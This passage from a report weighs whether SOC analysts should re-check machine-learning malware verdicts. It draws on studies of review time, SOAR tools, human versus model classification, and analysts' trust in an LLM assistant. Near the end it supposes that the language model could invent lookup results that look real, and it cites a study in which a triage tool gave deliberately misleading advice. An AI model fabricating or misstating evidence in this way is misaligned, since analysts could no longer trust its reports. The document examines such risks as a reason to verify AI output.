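The same trade-off appears in a mathematical model of an entire SOC. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated three detectors whose combined alerts went to analysts with limited time. They assumed that 2% of events were attacks and that analysts would confirm 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms they reviewed. The system acted automatically on every alert the analysts had no time to review.

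If *r* is the share of alerts that analysts review, the model's equations become

final detection = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10*r*)

final false-alarm rate = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95*r*).

Before any review, the detection rate was 0.984 and the false-alarm rate was 0.143. As the share of alerts reviewed rose from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.126 to 0.007, but the detection rate also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885.

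In 10,000 events with 200 attacks, reviewing every alert instead of 12% of them would prevent about 1,170 more needless responses but dismiss about 17 more attacks. That is roughly 68 needless responses prevented for each additional attack dismissed. If a needless response takes an hour, full review adds more work than it saves once a dismissed attack creates more than 68 hours of work, even before counting the analysts' time.

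Aljumaily and colleagues assumed the analyst's accuracy and measured none of these figures in a SOC, and they say the model still needs testing against real incidents. *SIR-Bench* (2026) gives lower figures for tier 2 analysts, who reportedly detect 85–90% of true positives and reject 70–80% of false positives, but it cites only "SOC operational data" as the source. If analysts confirmed 25% of false alarms instead of 5%, full review would lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.036 instead of 0.007.

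The fall in detection also follows from the model's assumptions. Automatic responses never fail, and an analyst can only accept or reject an alert, so any mistake by the analyst must lower detection. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that more review would look better if automatic responses sometimes failed. They also chose alerts for review at random, whereas a real SOC could choose them by score.

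In the equations of one simulation study, detection falls by the same amount with each additional alert reviewed, so it is highest with no review. False alarms also fall at a constant rate. If each review and each mistake has a fixed cost, the cheapest policy is therefore to review either nothing or everything, unless the two cost the same. The equations don't establish the study's conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between. An intermediate amount could be best if analysts reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, but the simulation didn't test that.

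Imperfect reviewers can also improve detection if they correct the model instead of vetoing its alerts. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), using 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal. Their system sent reviewers some of the programs it had classified as benign and used the answers to train the next week's model. It detected 72% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5% without reviewers, and 89% with 80 perfectly accurate reviews a day. Detection still rose to 82% when reviewers recognized 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign programs, the same accuracy that Aljumaily and colleagues later assumed.

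Miller and colleagues also simulated their reviewers. They took the correct answers from antivirus scans made at least eight months after each program first appeared, then added random errors. Real analysts' errors may not be random, especially if the analysts consult the same scanners that helped train the model. But the simulated reviewers could find malware the model had missed, because the system showed them files it had not flagged.

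## What the checking costs in time

Ten minutes per check is a convenient assumption for working out whether checking is worthwhile. A measured figure is hard to get because the time an analyst spends on an alert includes a lot of work that would be needed even if nobody doubted the model.

### The parts of an investigation

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how alerts are checked at a large university's SOC, which two doctoral students joined as tier 1 analysts. The analyst usually looks up an outside address in several threat-intelligence services, then traces it through the SIEM and two other systems to an internal machine and its owner. These systems don't pass results to each other, so the analyst copies values from one browser tab to another and waits. The paper reports that these lookups take up much of a shift, and that deciding whether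 the alert is a real intrusion takes a small fraction of the elapsed time. These findings are based on 14 months of fieldwork, not on timings of each step.

Only the first lookup in that chain checks whether something is malicious, which a malware model has already done. The rest trace the activity to a machine and a person, which someone would also have to do for a real infection. The table divides an investigation of ReportSync.exe in the same way.

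| Part | For ReportSync.exe | Necessary if the analyst already knew the verdict was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tools | Signing in to VirusTotal, the sandbox and the SIEM | Only the SIEM |
| Copying values | Pasting the hash into VirusTotal and the contacted address into the SIEM | Only the address |
| Waiting for results | Letting the sandbox run the file | Only to get addresses or filenames to search for on other machines |
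| Interpreting results | Deciding whether five detections mean malware | No, though the analyst would still have to work out what the file did |
| Finding the affected user | Tracing the connection to the payroll clerk's laptop | Yes |
| Writing the report | Recording the evidence and the decision in a ticket | Yes |

Duplicated work is the work an analyst could skip if the verdict were certain. The time isn't necessarily wasted, because the same checks expose the error when the model is wrong. If the model correctly labels ReportSync.exe as a remote-control program, calling the IT department to ask who installed it isn't duplicated work, because the label doesn't show who installed it.

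Estimates of each part's size are rough. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of SOC work, which assumes that triage takes 20% of the effort on an alert, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. Triage here includes validating the alert, while analysis establishes the scope and cause of a real incident. If that split is right, at most 10 minutes of a 50-minute investigation would duplicate the machine-learning model's work. The share would be much higher for a false alarm, because the analyst has no incident to analyze and can stop once the file looks harmless.

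*Ask Me Anything* (2017), which describes a conversational assistant for security workers, breaks down a whole shift instead. It gives 50% of the time to alert triage and 12.5% each to writing reports and handing over to the next shift. In an eight-hour day, these shares are exactly four hours and one hour each, so they are probably estimates. Neither breakdown separates machine-learning verdicts from other alerts.

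### Minutes per alert

The best-known surveys of SOCs don't give a figure for minutes per alert. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, has surveyed practitioners every year for a decade. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents' teams respond to endpoint alerts, the most common trigger. SOCs most often report the number of incidents handled, a measure that 70% of respondents named and that has come first in all ten surveys. The previous edition, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), which Elastic sponsored, found that 69% of SOCs compile their metrics wholly or mostly by hand, so timing each step of an investigation would add to the work.

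Published times also mix elapsed time with analyst effort. Casoria and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of analyst effort and that industry figures mostly record elapsed time. If an analyst starts a 10-minute sandbox run and reads another alert in the meantime, the check takes 10 minutes of elapsed time but perhaps two minutes of work.

Four other sources do give times in minutes. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, timed practicing analysts on staged alerts. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents a system for automating attack investigations, includes a user study of how long people take. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports what SOC operators told the researchers. The weakest evidence is *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey that ViB conducted for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating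 alerts and benefits if manual work looks slow.

| Source | Time per alert | Timed or estimated | Alerts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | About 15 minutes for a malware alert and an hour for a network intrusion alert | A script timed staged investigations | Alerts from an endpoint agent and a rule-based network detector |
| *SherAgent* | 10 to 20 minutes | A rounded range from a user study | High-severity alerts of all kinds |
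| *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* | About 10 minutes for tier 1, up to two hours for tier 2 | Operators' estimates | All alerts with a ticket |
| Prophet Security | Mean of about 75 minutes, median near 45 | Respondents' estimates | All alerts that get a thorough investigation |

None of these figures is for machine-learning verdicts alone. The first three, for one analyst's initial look, are close to one another, so 10 minutes is a reasonable assumption for a whole first pass. The duplicated part may take less time.

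Escalating an alert costs far more than the initial review. The 2019 estimate values an analyst's time at $70 an hour and assumes that half of all tickets take two more hours at a higher tier. On those assumptions, the average alert costs about $80, only $12 of it for tier 1. A quick check that keeps harmless files away from tier 2 could therefore save more than it costs, even if it settled only a minority of cases.

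Prophet Security's figures are hard to reconcile with its respondents' staffing. The median organization in the survey receives roughly 100 alerts a day. At 45 minutes each, they would take 75 hours, or the full shifts of more than nine analysts, yet 35% of the SOCs have fewer than ten full-time analysts to cover everything. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, since small teams may receive fewer alerts, but the most likely explanation is that many alerts never get the thorough investigation respondents had in mind when they answered.

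### Automated lookups in a test with Navy analysts

Much of the copying and waiting doesn't require a person. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools connect a SOC's other products and run a prepared sequence of steps, called a playbook, when an alert arrives. A playbook can enrich an alert by looking up its hash in VirusTotal and putting the result in a ticket.

Bridges and colleagues tested six commercial SOAR tools for a US Navy competition that offered $750,000 to the maker of the best one. The competition's rules kept the tools anonymous. Of the 24 participants, 21 came from four Navy SOCs and three from the researchers' laboratory. Their experience ranged from five months to 21 years. The researchers built a network of about 50 virtual machines with a SIEM, an endpoint agent, a sandbox and a ticketing system, and wrote step-by-step procedures for the participants.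 A script recorded which window each participant was using, second by second.

One scenario closely resembled the ReportSync.exe alert. The endpoint agent flagged a file and quarantined it. The analyst retrieved the file, submitted it to VirusTotal, and marked it benign, suspicious or malicious according to the score. The analyst then told the agent what to do with the file and opened a ticket if it was suspicious. Doing this by hand typically took about 15 minutes. A SOAR tool could run all these steps almost instantly.

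Other scenarios required more judgment. For a network intrusion alert, participants had to decide whether the intrusion was real and find every affected machine, which took about an hour by hand. Across the scenarios, four of the six tools reduced the average investigation time and the number of times analysts switched windows. The other two did about as well as no tool, and both had scored poorly on connecting to the network's data sources.

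The researchers graded each ticket for accuracy and completeness, and on average all six tools produced worse tickets than analysts working by hand. Some tools filled in a field for one investigation and left it blank for the next. If a tier 2 analyst has to repeat a lookup because the ticket doesn't give its result, that uses up part of the time saved at tier 1, though the researchers didn't follow tickets that far.

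The researchers also cut the internet connection and started a malware scenario to see how the tools behaved when their lookups failed. One tool finished its playbook and warned that some queries had not worked. Three stalled, and a cloud-based tool never started. The sixth finished but produced an incorrect result. Analysts who rely on automatic lookups need to know whether each one worked, or they may mistake a failed query for a clean result.

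Before the test, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature in a SOAR tool. Afterward, several worried about having too much of it. One asked for a "double check option" in case the automation made an error, and wanted to review tickets before closing them. Participants' preferences also predicted their performance poorly. The tool they liked best produced poor tickets and middling times, and the fastest tool got middling ratings.

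The result for malware alerts measures the speed of a lookup much better than its value. Under the written procedure, participants had to classify each file by its VirusTotal score, so a tool that copied the score quickly would reach the expected answer even if the score was wrong. The comparison with manual work was also weak, because only six of the 68 tests were done without a SOAR tool. Vendors had 13 working days to prepare and knew the procedures in advance. A SOC could get better results after months of adjustment, or worse ones if its alerts were less predictable than the researchers' scenarios.

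### Newer forms of enrichment

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that uses a language model to choose each query based on the last result, whereas a playbook follows steps written in advance. The assistant can therefore trace an outside address step by step to a person, and it also drafts the report. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, and the analyst still decides how to close the ticket. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long the manual work takes.

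That saving is much smaller than the one from the near-instant lookup in the Navy test, probably because the analyst still had to read the evidence and take responsibility for the decision. Banstola and colleagues point out that an assistant defeats its purpose if verifying its output takes longer than working the ticket by hand.

The simulations by Casoria and colleagues suggest that human involvement can greatly reduce the savings from a language model. They calculated how much a SOC could invest in a model and still expect, with high confidence, to save money overall. For the most accurate models, and with little uncertainty about their performance, the limit was about 10% of the SOC's ordinary operating costs. It rose to 80–90% when the model worked with full autonomy, but only to 20% when redoing the work it got wrong took no time. But the simulations leave out the work of containing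 attacks and recovering from them, so they can't show that a SOC would be wise to stop checking.

Evidence from working SOCs is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found production or field evidence in only a small subset of its 87 core studies. *After the Breach* (2024) found that only one of the 11 automated analysis systems it reviewed took the analyst's time into account, although such systems are usually built to reduce analysts' work.

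### Checking 295 alarms

The detector that raised 295 alarms was right about 95 malicious files and wrong about roughly 200 harmless ones. At 10 minutes each, checking every alarm would take about 49 hours, with about 16 going to the correct verdicts and 33 to the false alarms.

If the check clears 180 of the false alarms, the SOC spends 16 minutes for each one cleared. If the check makes so many of the same errors as the model that it clears only 100, the total stays at 49 hours, but the time per cleared alarm rises to 30 minutes. The table also includes checking times of 15 minutes, which is the manual time for a malware alert in the Navy test, and one minute, which is a guess at how long an analyst needs to read a lookup result that enrichment has already attached.

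| Minutes per check | Total for 295 alarms | Per false alarm cleared, if 180 are cleared | Per false alarm cleared, if 100 are cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 49 hours | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 74 hours | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

All the times in the table are below the 60 minutes assumed for a needless response, so checking saves time. But the same check wrongly dismisses 9 or 10 real infections, no matter how quickly it runs.

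### Delay, unopened alerts and fatigue

While an analyst checks a true alarm, the intruder can keep working. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another (the "breakout time"). In a Prophet Security survey, the median wait before an analyst picked up an alert was 23 minutes. If the alert fired as soon as the intruder arrived, a 10-minute check after that wait would end at minute 33, within the average breakout time, but an hour-long sandbox run would end at minute 83. The survey's mean wait was 55 minutes, which is longer than the average breakout time even without a check.

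The two averages come from different vendors and cover different organizations. CrowdStrike also found that 79% of the intrusions it detected involved no malware, so the 48-minute average may not fit an attack that begins with a file like ReportSync.exe. Still, the comparison suggests that a short check often adds less delay than the wait before it starts. When the endpoint agent has already blocked the file, the delay matters less for security, but the clerk may be waiting for a legitimate program.

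Time spent on one alert is also unavailable for the next. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines an uninvestigated rate, which is

alerts on which nobody reached a decision / all alerts.

If 50 alerts arrive during a shift and one analyst has six hours to check them, the analyst gets through 36 at 10 minutes each and leaves 28% uninvestigated. At 15 minutes each, the analyst gets through 24 and leaves 52% uninvestigated. A study that times completed investigations does not count the unopened alerts, even though one of them may be the real attack.

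The survey also cites measurements by Yang and colleagues in one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If analysts there spent 10 minutes checking every alert, they would spend nearly 1,700 hours for each one linked to an attack. No SOC could work that way, so software or an analyst taking a quick glance has to dismiss most alerts without re-checking them.

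According to the survey, analysts under this kind of load suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. The survey proposes measuring fatigue as the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some later hour, but its evidence for a drop consists of analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. If the drop is real, checks late in a shift take as long as early ones but catch fewer errors. Kersten and colleagues add that the lack of structure in tier 1 work makes inefficiency hard to spot and contributes to burnout, so some of the fatigue may come from how analysts check rather than how many checks they do.

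Delay and backlog are reasons to act on the model's verdict at once, but a needless shutdown can waste more time than the check takes. Isolating the payroll clerk's laptop for an hour loses about an hour of one person's work. If the flagged file is on a server that 40 people use, an hour offline loses 40 hours of work, and spending 10 minutes to avoid that is an easy choice. The check stops saving time once a real attack that it wrongly dismisses would create about 14 hours of work for the laptop, or about 750 hours for the server.

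An analyst with the authority to isolate machines can also take the laptop offline and run the lookup while it is disconnected. If the alarm is false, the clerk loses about 10 minutes. If the server were offline for the same 10 minutes, its 40 users would lose a combined nearly seven hours, which is a much stronger reason to check first.

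## Whether re-checking catches the model's errors

Ten minutes is a small price for a check that exposes wrong verdicts. To find out how often it does, a researcher would need three figures from a SOC:

- the share of the model's verdicts that analysts reversed
- the share of those reversals that were correct
- the number of wrong verdicts that analysts checked and confirmed.

The 295 alarms from the earlier example, about 200 of them false, show why one figure isn't enough. The table compares two checks that both flag 90% of the true alarms. The first wrongly flags 10% of the false alarms, while the second shares enough errors with the model to flag 50% of them. The comparison assumes that analysts always follow the check's result.

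| | Check flags 10% of false alarms | Check flags 50% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed | 64% | 37% |
| Reversals that are correct | 95% | 91% |
| Wrong verdicts confirmed | 20 | 100 |

The share of reversals that are correct hardly changes, but five times as many wrong verdicts go uncorrected. A SOC that reviewed only its reversals would think both checks were excellent.

### Why closed tickets can't supply the answer

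Calculating the last two figures requires knowing which files were malicious. A SOC's closed tickets are convenient, but often record only what the analyst decided. If an analyst finds no detections for ReportSync.exe on VirusTotal and closes the alert as a false positive, the ticket will record a false positive even if the file was stealing payroll data. A researcher who treated tickets as the truth would conclude that every reversal was correct and that analysts never confirmed a wrong verdict.

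The problem gets worse if the SOC trains its next model on those tickets. That model will learn some of the lookup's mistakes, so the two will share more errors.

Yang and colleagues had a better source for their study of the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They used forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, which SOC analysts wrote after collecting logs, program files and copies of affected machines. Investigations took an average of 53 days for the 28 attacks with usable dates, so no SOC could investigate every alert this way. Even with this much evidence, the analysts identified how the attacker got in for only 78% of the attacks.

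Labels for ordinary alerts were less certain. The address that seemed to belong to the most persistent attacker, active on 573 days, actually belonged to an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the SOC's blocking system.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing files they already know to be malicious or harmless. This makes the work less realistic but lets them count the mistakes.

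### People and models classify the same 20 files

For *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) built an online game in which 110 people classified 20 Windows files, 11 malicious and 9 benign, from sandbox reports. The players were 38 experts, most of them from industry, and 72 students with some training in malware analysis.

Each report started blank, and players chose which of 15 sections to add, such as network traffic or the processes the file had started. They had an hour for all 20 files. A correct answer scored 20 points, minus one for each added section that contained information, and a wrong answer scored zero. This encouraged players to add only the sections they considered most useful.

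The experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 files correctly in 29 minutes, and the novices classified 13.7 correctly in about 45 minutes. Nobody got all 20 right. The five experts with at least ten years' experience each made two or three mistakes.

The researchers also trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 21,944 other reports, half of them about malicious files. The random forest classified 17 of the 20 files correctly and the neural network 16, about as many as the average expert. But the models used every section available to them, while the experts opened about four per file.

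The people and the models also relied on different information. This table leaves out the VirusTotal sections, which the models didn't receive.

| Rank | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network traffic | Resources | Resources |
| 2 | Processes | Services | Sections of the file |
| 3 | File activity | Header information | Network traffic |
| 4 | Digital signature | Network traffic | Libraries loaded |
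| 5 | Registry changes | Digital signature | Header information |

Both models ranked resources (the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program) first, and the experts ranked them last. The researchers found that malware often hides other programs or large blocks of data there. The rankings aren't strictly comparable, because the experts' ranking is based on how often they opened each section, while the models' rankings estimate how much each section contributed to the result. Still, an expert who reads a sandbox report does more than repeat the model's work.

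Experts can catch errors that models share. Both models classified a piece of adware as benign and WinDirStat, a harmless disk-usage viewer, as malicious. At least 70% of the experts classified each file correctly. Checking one model against the other would therefore have missed the mistake on WinDirStat, but a person would probably have caught it. Every expert who recognized the adware had looked at its network traffic, which showed it contacting a suspicious domain.

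Experts made different mistakes, though. Most of them misclassified three files, and the random forest got two of those right.

Suppose the experts had reviewed only the 12 files the random forest flagged, and a majority vote had decided each case. Ten of those files were malicious. The experts would have reversed two verdicts, correctly clearing WinDirStat but also clearing a real file infector, which is malware that inserts itself into other programs. They would have confirmed the other false alarm, a keyboard-shortcut program the researchers had written, which intercepts keystrokes much as some spyware does. They would never have seen the adware, because the random forest didn't flag it.

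So one of the two reversals would have been correct, and one of the two wrong verdicts would have gone uncorrected. Twelve files are far too few to estimate a rate. The players also never saw a model's verdict, and seeing one might have changed their answers.

Individual experts misclassified about 15% of the malicious files and 26% of the benign ones, compared with 25% and 43% for novices. If an expert with this accuracy judged the 295 alarms, the expert's "malicious" verdict would raise the probability that a file was malicious from 32% to 61%. A novice's would raise it to only 45%. People might do worse on real false alarms, since those are the harmless files that a model scores as most like malware. But they might do better without a game that charged them for information.

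In another test, Aonzo and colleagues gave the models only the information that the five best experts had used. In one version of this test, the experts had classified all 13 files correctly, but each model classified only five correctly. The researchers filled in the missing information with the most common values from the training data, which probably made the models less accurate. Two or three telling details can be enough for an expert but may not be enough for a model trained on complete reports.

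### Misleading antivirus labels

The game's antivirus labels were the closest thing in it to wrong advice from a machine. The researchers included VirusTotal results for four files, and two were misleading. The table covers only players who looked at these results.

| File and VirusTotal result | Experts correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, 10 detections | 29 of 31 | 59 of 64 |
| Benign, no detections | 27 of 29 | 57 of 63 |
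| Benign (WinDirStat), 5 detections | 23 of 28 | 20 of 61 |
| Malicious, no detections | 28 of 28 | 49 of 61 |

Two-thirds of the novices called WinDirStat malicious after seeing five detections, the same number ReportSync.exe had in the earlier example. WinDirStat's sandbox report contained evidence that it was harmless. The program had read many files but written none, whereas ransomware has to change files to encrypt them. The labels may not have caused every mistake, since some experts who hadn't seen them also misjudged the file.

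None of the experts who saw the misleading clean result believed it. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that analysts expect new malware to evade scanners but tend to trust a reported detection. If analysts in SOCs do the same, a clean lookup may do less harm than the earlier calculations assumed, because experienced analysts won't always accept it. False alarms shared by several engines would remain a problem, particularly for junior analysts, who do most of the triage.

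Analysts also cannot always tell which of their answers need another look. For about half of the experts, mistakes outnumbered the files they said they were unsure about.

### Studies of wrong AI advice

To measure how well analysts correct a model, researchers would have to show them wrong verdicts and let them use their normal tools. The Navy analysts' false-conclusion rates don't measure this, because the analysts had almost nothing else to check.

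In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They report that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. Their findings offer little evidence of this willingness, which could be a serious weakness in human checking. One analyst said that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. That comment is an opinion about a useful tool rather than an observed case of someone accepting a wrong verdict.

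Rastogi and colleagues also describe a pilot test in which analysts triaged ten alerts. With explanations adapted to the analyst's role, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64% with basic explanations. But a model can be confident and wrong, and an analyst whose trust follows its confidence could accept those errors. The researchers don't report how many wrong verdicts the analysts corrected.

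In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants, not all of them professional analysts, work through a simulated series of alerts with an AI triage tool that sometimes gave deliberately misleading recommendations. Some participants accepted its advice more readily as they went on and spent less time on each decision. Others became skeptical after the tool made an early mistake and kept overriding it even when its later advice was correct. Participants were also more likely to accept advice that was worded assertively.

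These patterns are plausible, but the explanation for the skepticism needs a better test. All the participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so the experiment had no comparison group that didn't see the early mistakes. The written results also omit how many misleading recommendations people corrected or followed. The researchers excluded outside intelligence feeds from the simulation, so participants couldn't check a recommendation the way a SOC analyst might.

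*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of an AI assistant's explanations measurably affected how accurately people decided. None of these studies reports how often analysts correct the model's errors when they use their usual checking tools.

### Closures that don't correct a model

Even an accurate record of every reversal would overstate the number of errors caught if it counted benign triggers, such as a remote-control program that the model identified correctly but that IT had installed.

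Yang and colleagues classified 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Reason for the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attempted attack that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside security companies testing the network with the SOC's knowledge. Another 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, unrelated to any attack. The researchers, helped by two SOC analysts, counted only alerts with clear evidence of a legitimate explanation, so the true share of benign triggers could be higher. The unknown alerts may include more benign triggers, as well as false alarms and possibly attacks that the SOC missed.

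These counts support what practitioners told Alahmadi and colleagues, that most of what people call false positives are benign triggers. But the counts come from one research center, and written rules produced the alerts. The share of benign triggers could be very different for a model that classifies files.

A SOC could learn more from its closed alerts by recording "wrong verdict" and "correct verdict, permitted activity" separately. The analyst's judgment might still be wrong, but the SOC would stop counting every alert about an approved remote-control program as an error that re-checking caught.

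### Few false alarms and many missed files

Checking also catches fewer errors when the model raises fewer false alarms. An older study, *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020), found that four commercial detectors raised very few false alarms but missed a great deal of malware. It tested them on 3,536 files, 2,554 malicious and 982 benign. One detector used signatures on individual computers, one used machine learning on individual computers, and two used machine learning to inspect files crossing the network.

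All four had nearly perfect precision, meaning that almost every file they flagged was malicious. But each detected only 34% to 55% of the malware, and 37% of it was missed by all four. These missed files included every polyglot, a file that works as more than one file type.

When nearly all of the files a model flags are malicious, re-checking can do more harm than good. If 99 of 100 flagged files are malicious, a second check that flags 90% of malicious files and 10% of harmless ones will probably clear the one harmless file, but it will also clear about ten malicious ones. More than nine out of ten of the verdicts it overturns will have been correct.

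The precision in this test doesn't carry over to an ordinary company, however, because 72% of the test files were malicious. A detector that catches half of all malware and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign files would raise about 1,277 true alarms and two false ones in the test, for a precision of 99.8%. In a company with 100 malicious files among 100,000, the same detector would raise 50 true alarms and about 200 false ones, for a precision of 20%. A SOC therefore needs to estimate precision from its own alerts before deciding that re-checking would catch few errors.

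The detection rates don't describe today's products either. The test is several years old and left out products that consult a cloud service. The researchers also chose difficult files, including hundreds of malicious ones that no detector had seen before. A revised version of the paper contrasts these results with an April 2022 evaluation by the testing company AV-TEST, which gave 17 of 20 products full marks for protection and reported an average detection rate of 99.8% for new malware. Bridges and colleagues suspect that such tests are too easy. How much malware a SOC's detector misses will depend on what attackers send it.

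Re-checking only flagged files can't reduce the share of malicious files that the model misses. Pairing a detector on individual computers with one on the network raised detection to about 60%, but only because both examined every file. An analyst who consults a second scanner only after the first raises an alarm gets none of that improvement.

Attacks on a network can escape detection in the same way. Yang and colleagues compared their alerts with 11 successful attacks and found the monitoring tool had missed four. Users noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the rest. In another case, an attacker broke into a database server at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst disconnected the server at 7:11. If the attacker had not started scanning,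 the SOC might not have noticed the break-in.

An alarm about one event can therefore lead an analyst to an earlier event that raised no alarm. This benefit comes from scoping the incident, not from checking whether the original verdict was right. The table shows which errors each kind of check can reveal.

| Check | Harmless file wrongly flagged | Correct verdict on permitted activity | Malware that raised no alarm |
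|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scanner lookup | Yes, unless the engines make the same mistake | No, since other engines may correctly identify the program too | Only if someone looks up the unflagged file |
| Threat-intelligence search | Seldom, because the lack of a match proves little | No | Yes, if the SOC searches its logs for known malicious addresses or hashes |
| Sandbox detonation | Yes, if the file runs properly and its behavior makes sense | No, since permission doesn't appear in the report | Only if someone submits the unflagged file |
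| Log query | Yes, if the records explain where the file came from and what it did | Partly, by showing which account installed it | Yes, if another alert or a wider search leads to it |
| Asking the user or IT department | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes, if they noticed something unusual |

Checking unflagged files at random would take far too long. In the example with 100,000 files, the detector misses five malicious ones, or roughly one in every 20,000 unflagged files. At ten minutes per check, an analyst would spend more than 3,300 hours finding each one. Even if the detector missed half of the malware, finding each one would take about 330 hours. Checking files that scored just below the alarm threshold would make more sense, but malware with a very low score would still go unnoticed.

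## Whether re-checking restores analysts' confidence

If checking mainly gives analysts confidence, a check will rarely change their decision, so counting reversals can't test that claim. A better test is to keep the evidence the same and change how the analyst sees it. For example, one version of the ReportSync.exe alert could contain the sentence "5 of 70 engines flagged this file", and another could contain a picture of the VirusTotal page with the same count. If analysts accept the picture but reject the sentence, they want something from a check besides its result.

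Banstola and colleagues came close to running this test without planning to, when they changed how their AI assistant presented its evidence.

### Correct results that analysts rejected

The researchers gave experienced analysts access to the assistant for the last four months of the fieldwork, starting on April 29, 2026. For each alert, it ran the usual lookups, drafted the report that would close the ticket, and gave a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious. The verdicts came from a language model, and many of the alerts came from written signatures, so the study doesn't show how analysts treat a malware classifier's labels.

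At first, the assistant reported each lookup as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

On May 28, the researchers added screenshots to the assistant's drafts. Whenever the assistant queried a service, a background browser captured the corresponding web page. The researchers noticed an obvious change in analysts' attitude. Over the last four weeks of the usage records, analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant.

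Banstola and colleagues also measured how much of each draft survived into the report the analyst filed. They scored reuse by comparing the words in the two texts, with 100% meaning the analyst kept essentially everything. A report an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50%, because it has to mention the same addresses and machines. Median reuse was 50.0% for the three tickets before the screenshots and 96.7% for the 105 after them. The means were closer, at 66.0% and 86.1%.

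### Other reasons for the change

Three tickets are too few for a baseline. One early draft scored at least 95%, so the mean and median imply that the other two scored about 50%. The striking "before" figure therefore reflects just two reports that somebody rewrote. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive.

Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. They may have picked alerts they expected it to handle well, and they presumably got better at picking. Three of the six analysts accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets, so a change in one person's habits could shift the figures a good deal.

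The assistant's instructions also changed. Analysts could write their own, describing how they liked to investigate and how the report should look, and on July 17 the researchers added a new standard version that changed only the report's layout. Median reuse was 98.2% for the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions, 94.2% for the 15 that used the new standard version and 69.8% for the 38 that used the original. At least 35 of those 38 had screenshots, so screenshots alone probably don't explain the rise to 96.7%. But the analysts who wrote their own instructions may simply have been the keenest users.

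Even if a perfectly controlled study found that analysts reused more drafts when screenshots were included, the reason would be hard to determine. Analysts in this SOC had always attached screenshots to their reports, and reviewers expected them, so an analyst could reject a draft without screenshots as incomplete while believing every word of it. Analysts kept at least some of the assistant's screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets and added their own on 51 of the 108. These counts are as consistent with routine documentation as with confidence in the drafts.

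The test is also flawed because the two formats contained the same lookup result, but only the screenshot ruled out the possibility that the language model had invented it. The model wrote the text and could have made up a result that looked just like a real one. It couldn't produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the page. The analyst who repeated every query therefore had good reason to guard against invented results.

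A cleaner experiment would compare screenshots with text that ordinary software copied directly from the source, without a language model. The assistant's interface displayed each tool's raw response, at least in its final version. If analysts could see those responses in May and still wanted screenshots, the confidence explanation would look stronger, but the study doesn't establish when that feature was added.

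The episode does show that accurate results weren't enough for these analysts, who also wanted to be able to confirm a result without redoing the work. That is partly a wish for confidence, but confirming a result is also an easy way to find one type of error, so the two accounts of re-checking are harder to separate here than they first seemed.

### Keeping the evidence and changing the verdict

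Analysts who reused a draft didn't necessarily accept its conclusion. They kept some or all of the text on 98 of the 108 tickets, but their verdict matched the assistant's on only 72. On 34 tickets they deleted the assistant's recommended action and filed a report recommending none. Even on those tickets they kept most of the draft's investigation, with median reuse of 94.2%.

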